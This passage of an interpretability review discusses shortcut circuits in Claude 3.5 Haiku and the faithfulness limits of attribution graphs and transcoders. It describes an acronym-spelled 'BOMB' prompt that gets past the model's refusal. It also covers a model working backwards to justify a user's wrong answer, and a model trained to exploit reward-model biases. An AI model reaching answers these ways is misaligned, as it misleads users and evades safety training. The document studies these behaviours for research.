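Some shortcuts cause trouble by switching off a check. When Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it writes "Pickleball", a reasonable guess at how such a sentence would continue, although Batkin is an invented person. When a user asks the same thing as a question, the model apologises and says that it can't find a record of him. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model declines by default in this setting, because features that indicate a conversation between a user and an assistant directly activate a group of "can't answer" features, which lead to the apology. Features for unfamiliar names, which also seem to be on by default, activate this group too.

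The model can answer questions about Michael Jordan because features for him excite a group of "known answer" features, and both inhibit the "can't answer" group. Interventions by Lindsey and colleagues support this account. In the Batkin prompt, the model normally gave a 99.7% probability to the word that begins the apology. When they excited the "known answer" features, "chess" became the most likely output, at 51%.

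The same mechanism can produce wrong answers. When asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. They appeared to respond to Karpathy's name even though the model had no correct title to give. When the researchers strongly inhibited these features, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model declined to name a paper.

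The researchers also produced the error on purpose by strongly activating the "known answer" features. The model normally declines to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, but with this change it credited him with a book called "The Batson Principle".

These results are good evidence that recognising a name can suppress the default, but they tell us less about how the model chose the title. Karpathy works on deep learning and the paper is famous in that field, so a general association is a plausible explanation, but the interventions didn't test it. The model may also have had some knowledge of Karpathy's papers, because later in the same answer it backtracked and named a 2015 paper that he did write. The default would have prevented the false claim, but only because the model would have given no title at all.

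The account is also incomplete. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan.

### Right letters, missing meaning

Haiku can also produce a word without representing what it means. Lindsey and colleagues gave it a phrase whose initials spell "BOMB" and asked it to put the letters together and explain how to make one. The model refuses when asked directly, but here it wrote the word, began to comply, and refused only in the next sentence.

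In the attribution graph, separate paths took the first letter of each word and promoted outputs containing that letter. Their contributions added up to "BOMB", but nothing earlier in the model combined the letters into the concept of a bomb, so nothing triggered the refusal mechanism. Even after writing the word, the model did not at first connect it with the request for instructions.

An intervention supported this explanation. When the researchers activated a feature for making a bomb right after the model wrote the word, the model could refuse at once. Activating features for bombs in general never made refusal the most likely response and raised its probability to at most 6%. So the missing step was connecting the word to the request. The letter paths produced the correct spelling, so a test of spelling alone would not have revealed the problem.

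### Working backwards from a suggested answer

In another case, the shortcut started from the user's own suggestion. The researchers asked Haiku for a calculation that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that the user had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model can't calculate this cosine directly. It wrote down 0.8, which is the value that gives 4 when multiplied by 5. (The actual cosine is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians.)

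In the graph, the 4 from the prompt and the upcoming multiplication by 5 led to 0.8. Inhibiting the features for either number, or for division by 5, moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's working changed to match the new suggestion. The model can calculate the square root of 0.64, and on that problem it reached the correct result whatever answer the user suggested.

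These tests make it fairly clear which path produced 0.8. They don't show why the model used the suggestion, because attribution graphs don't trace what determines where the heads attend. The model had no working method of its own in this example, so there may have been no correct path for the shortcut to override.

### Chocolate in the soup

Training meant to instil a motive can also create a shortcut around it. Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents that described these biases, then trained it further to act on some of them. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. When asked for the best ingredient for a soup, the model answered "Chocolate".

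Lindsey and colleagues found features in this model that represent the idea of reward-model biases. One of them was active in all 100 conversations they tried, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the conversation format. These features promoted the chocolate answer both directly and through features for baking ingredients, but only weakly. Features for ordinary recipe topics, such as herbs, had stronger direct connections to "chocolate".

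The researchers suggest that training built a direct link from recipes to chocolate, in addition to strengthening the general tendency to please reward models. The comparison with other biases is consistent with this. The invented documents also described a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself, and the model often wrote such a verse even though it was never trained to. Inhibiting the bias features reduced the probability of such a verse from about 48% to 12%, so this behavior seems to depend largely on the general tendency.

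In the soup example, however, the intervention tested the weaker route. Inhibiting the bias features changed the answer from "chocolate" to "vegetables", but the direct route could still matter more. Suppose the direct route adds 3 to the logit of "chocolate", the bias features add 1, and "vegetables" has a logit of 3.5. Removing either contribution would then change the answer. The inhibition also pushed the features to negative values, which may have lowered the logit of "chocolate" by more than the features had originally added.

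The graph is therefore the only evidence for the claim that the direct route dominates. To test this claim, someone would have to remove the connections from the recipe features to "chocolate" while leaving the bias features active.

### When a shortcut is the better choice

Many shortcuts are accurate and take less computation than working through every step. Suppose a direct association gives the right answer to 95% of ordinary questions, while each lookup in a two-step chain succeeds 90% of the time, so the whole chain is right only 81% of the time. If a changed fact makes the association wrong but doesn't affect the chain, the association is still more accurate overall until such changes affect about 15% of questions. Training on ordinary text would favour the association, and an ordinary test would show no problem.

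Evidence on written reasoning also suggests that extra steps are often unnecessary. Sprague and colleagues, cited by Pan and colleagues, analyzed 20 benchmarks and found that writing out the steps helped mainly with mathematics and symbolic logic. On other tasks it helped much less or even made results worse. This analysis doesn't directly compare shortcuts with multi-step computation, because a model can also perform several steps internally before it writes anything.

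A shortcut fails when the answer depends on something the shortcut doesn't use, and that thing is different from usual. The association between "Dallas" and "Austin" doesn't account for which state Dallas is in, which matters only when someone changes that fact. Similarly, the model can recognise Karpathy's name without being able to recall one of his papers. By contrast, Haiku's addition paths each use only part of the problem but together cover all of it. The bracket errors differ because some heads had the right answer but the model gave them too little weight.

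It can be hard to tell from a correct answer whether a shortcut has ignored something important. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the case of a 45-year-old man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and asked which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model suggested chest pain, which helps distinguish heart failure from acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Features for both conditions contributed to the answer. The heart failure features received input from the swelling and breathlessness, but the acute coronary syndrome features received only weak input from any of the symptoms. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model had compared the two diagnoses or had simply linked heart problems with chest pain. Both methods produce the same question for this patient, but they might not for someone with less typical symptoms.

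## How far the traced paths can be trusted

Most of the direct paths researchers have reported in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including the one from "Dallas" to "Austin", are edges in attribution graphs. These graphs describe the replacement model, whose design favours short paths. A direct edge may therefore mean that Haiku skips a step, or only that the replacement model does.

### How the tool shortens paths

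The replacement model's features form a cross-layer transcoder, so called because each feature can contribute to the MLP output of its own layer and of every later one:

$$\hat{y}^{\,\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $\hat{y}^{\,\ell}$ is the predicted output of the MLP in layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell'}$ contains the activations of the features in layer $\ell'$, and the matrix $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ determines what those features contribute to $\hat{y}^{\,\ell}$. A per-layer transcoder has only the term with $\ell' = \ell$, so each feature contributes only to the MLP output of its own layer.

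Ameisen and colleagues chose the cross-layer transcoder because models often repeat the same information layer after layer. The residual stream tends to grow as it passes through a model, so later layers have to amplify a concept to keep it readable. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a per-layer transcoder produced a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed them into features in the first layer. In their comparison, paths from input to output averaged 2.3 in length with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones.

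Shorter graphs are easier to read, and one missing feature is less likely to break a chain, but they can also leave out interactions, as the Copenhagen example shows. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforce each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer graph does not show this interaction. If it also happens in the original model, the cross-layer graph is mechanistically unfaithful, meaning it reaches the right output by a different mechanism.

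The same could be true of the direct edge from "Dallas" to "Austin". The original model might have an intermediate step whose result the transcoder predicts directly from "Dallas". This doubt applies less to the path through "Texas", because it appeared in the graph even though the design tends to leave such steps out.

### A two-step circuit that became one step

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested whether training pushes these transcoders to skip steps. The researchers set the weights of a small network by hand, so they knew its circuit. From four inputs that are each 1 or −1, it computes

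$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons. One of them computes $a - b - 1$ and replaces negative results with zero, so it outputs 1 only when $a$ is 1 and $b$ is −1. The other three cover the remaining ways in which a pair can differ. The second layer has one neuron, which adds up the four outputs and subtracts 1. The result is positive only if both pairs differ.

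When trained with a strong enough penalty on active features, the cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, but its second-layer features never became active. Instead, eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table that gave the final result directly. Cutting the connection between the layers in the original network destroys the answer, so the network does rely on an intermediate step, which a per-layer transcoder captured and the cross-layer transcoder did not.

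The researchers attribute the problem to the sparsity penalty, the part of the training objective that keeps most features inactive. The penalty depends on the length of the vector formed by joining a feature's outputs to all layers. A feature that writes with strength 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of $\sqrt{1+1+1+1} = 2$, while four separate features that each write with strength 1 to one layer have a total length of 4. Using one feature for several layers therefore adds less to the penalty than using a separate feature for each, so training favours early features that replace later ones.

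The evidence from real language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while a per-layer transcoder had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, cross-layer graphs attributed nearly all of the contribution to the answer to the first two layers, while per-layer graphs spread it evenly across layers.

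The two tools also produced conflicting explanations of how Gemma continues the MIT software licence with "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". In the per-layer graph, features for lists of present-tense verbs combined with features for forms of "sell". The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to the verb features and looked like pure memorisation. Suppressing the verb features made the model predict "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence, so these features can influence the output. But Gemma's true circuit is unknown, and the researchers accept that some of the structure in the per-layer graph may be an artefact of the transcoder.

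They suggest a separate penalty on what a feature writes to each layer, but have not tested it. A reader who tried it on Qwen 3 reported little change in how active features were distributed over the layers.

### Memorisation by the tool

A per-layer transcoder can also learn a shortcut that the model lacks. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, demonstrated this with a network that computes the absolute value of each number in a list. Two neurons per number are enough:

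$$|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$$

The original network applies ReLU to each number in a list separately, leaving positive numbers unchanged and turning negative ones into zero. A transcoder trained on random lists learned almost exactly these units. Olah then made one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a feature that detected this list and produced the entire output for it, although the original network still treated every number separately. The transcoder did this because one active feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than three.

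Ordinary text contains many repeated phrases, so a transcoder could do something similar with a familiar sentence. A feature that links a common phrase to its ending is therefore weak evidence that the model itself memorised the phrase.

Olah reduced the problem by training the transcoder to match the network's Jacobian, which describes how each output responds to a small change in each input. In the original network, changing the first input affects only the first output, but the memorising feature made the first three outputs respond together. Matching the Jacobian removed that feature. Olah treats the result as preliminary and doubts that an exact match would be desirable for language models, where many features share the same neurons.

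### How well the graphs predict interventions

Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured how much later features changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence that the graph predicted was 0.72, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical and 0 that they were unrelated. This is fairly good agreement, but the comparison used absolute values, so it couldn't reveal whether effects that the graph showed as excitation were really inhibition, or the reverse. The researchers also kept the attention patterns fixed.

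A broader test compared the effects of the same changes in the original model and the replacement model. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (an angle of about 37 degrees). The errors grew over later layers, with the direction of the effects drifting gradually and their size sometimes becoming badly wrong. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar problems with direction. The graph is therefore a better guide to what happens a few layers after a change than to what happens many layers later.

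Some of the influence in a graph is also unexplained because it starts in error terms. In one graph of the 18-layer test model, 61% of the influence on the output came from the input tokens through the cross-layer transcoder's features, compared with 37% for per-layer transcoders. Switching to per-layer transcoders to avoid shortened paths can therefore leave more of the computation unexplained.

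Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They drew their published case studies from that quarter, and they believe that even these cover only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The case studies can show that a kind of path exists, but not how common it is.

### What fixed attention patterns hide

Some direct edges leave out an important part of the computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has direct edges from "Sally" features at the first mention to features that promote "Sally" at the end, and to the output. Because the graph holds attention patterns fixed, it doesn't show why the heads attended to "Sally" and not to another word, so the explanation omits that the name came after an earlier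 "Aunt".

The omission looks more like a shortcut in a multiple-choice question. Haiku answers "B" when asked when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph mainly shows information about "B" going to the output, as if the model had copied a letter without considering the dates. But Ameisen and colleagues found three features that seem to mark correct answers, and their interventions showed that these features matter.

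In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, described a way to add the missing information. A head's attention score, before softmax, compares the query from one position with the key from another. If the residual stream at each position is a sum of feature vectors, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j \left(u_i^{\mathsf T}\, W_{QK}\, v_j\right)$$

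Here $a_i$ and $u_i$ are the activation and direction of a query-side feature, $b_j$ and $v_j$ are those of a key-side feature, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. A large term identifies a pair of features that drew the head's attention. The method also calculates how much each head contributed to each edge in the graph.

For "Aunt Sally", the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. An earlier group of heads had already moved information about "Aunt" to the position of "Sally". The researchers removed the aunt-and-uncle features from the key side of 3% to 10% of the model's heads, without changing what those heads copied. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and produced generic names for aunts instead.

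Attention to a token can itself depend on several signals. When the aunt is called Mary Sue and the text ends with "Aunt Mary", one signal links "Mary" to the token that followed it earlier, and another links the two mentions of an aunt's name. Both increase attention to "Sue". Heads also seemed to back each other up. When the researchers prevented other heads from changing where they attended, they needed to alter fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect.

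In the multiple-choice example, heads tended to attend to correct answers in general, and more strongly when the prompt called for a choice between options. So the direct edge for "B" was the last part of a longer computation that included judging the dates.

In their new method, Kamath and colleagues put features into the residual stream at every layer, because the number of routes through heads grows exponentially with the distance between two features. As a result, the effects that pass through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied. The method explains the attention score for each position, but does not automatically identify why competing positions received less attention. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* proposes another approach, which divides the space where queries and keys interact into a small number of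 interpretable components.

### Several circuits for one task

Searching for the circuit behind a whole task raises a different problem. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for several circuits in GPT-2 that could each choose the right name in sentences about Mary and John. They used a strict kind of circuit they call a sheaf, which must perform the task with every other connection set to zero. After finding one sheaf, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

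Two sheaves had perfect accuracy, one with 1,158 connections and the other with 1,289, but they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of those used in either. On other tasks, the overlap was 5% to 11%. In 20 searches on the name task, the sheaves averaged 99.6% accuracy, but only 11 connections appeared in all of them.

Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms are active in the undamaged model and that each can support the task, but their results suggest a more cautious reading. The second sheaf works perfectly in isolation. Yet when they removed the first sheaf from the full model, accuracy fell to 46%, about the level of guessing, even though 1,193 of the second sheaf's connections remained. Perhaps the 96 connections that the two sheaves share are essential, or the rest of the model interferes.

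An invented example shows how interference could produce this pattern. Suppose six connections add 5, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1 to the margin in favour of "Mary", and all the others together subtract 12, leaving a margin of 6. The pairs 5 + 1, 4 + 2 and 3 + 3 each reproduce that margin on their own, and no two pairs share a connection. But removing any one pair from the full model reduces the margin to zero. All six connections belong to one sum, so finding three sufficient pairs does not mean that the model has two spare mechanisms.

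The paper's theorem uses a similar idea. It assumes that, near the prompts in question, each connection adds a roughly fixed vector to the part of the output that decides the answer. A circuit's output is then the sum of its connections' vectors. A set of $n$ connections has $2^n$ subsets, and GPT-2 has about 32,500 connections. With so many subsets, some with little overlap must have nearly the same sum. If the right answer leads by a large enough margin, the small differences between those sums don't change the prediction. The theorem therefore proves that several faithful circuits exist under these assumptions, but not that the model relies on each separately.

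The smallest sheaf shows that connections that can produce an answer may not be the ones that normally do. It has three connections: from the input to the first MLP, from there to the values that head 10.7 copies, and from head 10.7 to the output. In isolation, it chooses the right name 86.7% of the time. In the full model, however, head 10.7 is a copy-suppression head that usually makes "Mary" less likely.

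One likely explanation is that the sheaf gives the head nothing to compare positions with. The head would then attend equally to every token and suppress "John" twice as much as "Mary", because "John" occurs twice. That gives the right answer by a method the head does not use in the full model.

Cutting any one of these connections in the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or above, while cutting any two reduced it to about 31%. This is puzzling because the three form a single chain, so one cut should break it. Chen and colleagues also found accurate circuits that included none of the three connections when they searched separately for each of the two possible orders of the names.

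The search method affects the result too. One common method found different circuits when only the names in the sentences changed, and another gave results that depended on the order in which it examined the heads. A third method was more consistent when given a stricter goal. Its circuits from different random starts overlapped by as little as 6% when they only had to choose the right name, but by at least 34% when they had to match the model's full set of next-word probabilities.

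Li and Subramani, who found that circuits of whole heads and MLPs are consistent but hardly specific to a task, also compared two search methods. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the circuits that one method found for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. So changing the method could alter a circuit more than changing the task did. In preliminary results, circuits made of features were no more consistent or specific than those made of neurons or larger components.

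### Can patching wake a dormant path?

Interventions can also mislead. Subspace patching copies only the component of an activation that lies along a chosen direction. In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued that this may change the answer through a parallel path that the model wasn't using.

A simple case needs two numbers. The first records which name is correct, as 1 or −1, but later layers ignore it. The second is always 0, although later layers would respond if it changed. Suppose a researcher runs a prompt with activation $h = (-1, 0)$ and patches in information from another prompt with $s = (1, 0)$. Replacing the whole activation has no effect on the output, because the second number stays at 0. Now the researcher patches only along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$:

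$$h' = h + \big((s - h)\cdot v\big)\,v = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The second number has become 1, a value it had on neither prompt, and this changes the output. But only the first number carries the name, and it doesn't affect the output. Patching the two together makes it look as if the model uses the diagonal direction to represent the name when it doesn't. Makelov and colleagues reported a case of this kind in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small on the name task.

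Wu and colleagues replied that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because it would also cover explanations that most researchers would accept. A model can spread one piece of information over many neurons, so a useful direction may include parts that have no effect on later layers. Wu and colleagues attributed the reported cases to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches.

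The disagreement is about which real cases count as illusions, and it doesn't affect the arithmetic of the simple case. A useful check is to patch the whole activation too. If patching a small part has a much larger effect than patching the whole, the smaller patch may have activated a dormant path, though other information in the full activation could also have cancelled the effect. The number helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in GPT-J passes this check, since patching it had somewhat less effect than patching the full state.

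### Testing one path on one prompt

Suppose a researcher wants to show that Haiku uses a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". No single test would be enough, but together these would make a strong case:

- **Trace the prompt with different tools.** The direct edge should also appear with per-layer transcoders or the model's own neurons. If it turns into a chain through "Texas", the cross-layer transcoder probably skipped a step.
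- **Explain the attention.** The researcher should identify the heads that carry information from "Dallas" and what makes them attend there. If they do so because of a "Texas" feature, the path isn't independent of the middle step.
- **Block only the direct path in the original model.** "Texas" should stay at its normal value, and the replacement values should come from comparable prompts, so that they remain in the normal range. Running the test with later components free to respond, and again with them held fixed, would show whether a backup hides the effect.
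- **Send different information along the path.** If values from the "Oakland" prompt replace those from "Dallas" on this path alone, the logit of "Sacramento" should rise by about the predicted amount. Patching the full activation would help to rule out a dormant path.
- **Use controls.** Blocking other paths of similar strength should have less effect on "Austin", and blocking this one should do little harm on unrelated prompts.

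The effect on the output matters most in these tests. The California swap already provides evidence of such an effect for the path through "Texas", but the case for the direct path still depends on the edges in the graph.
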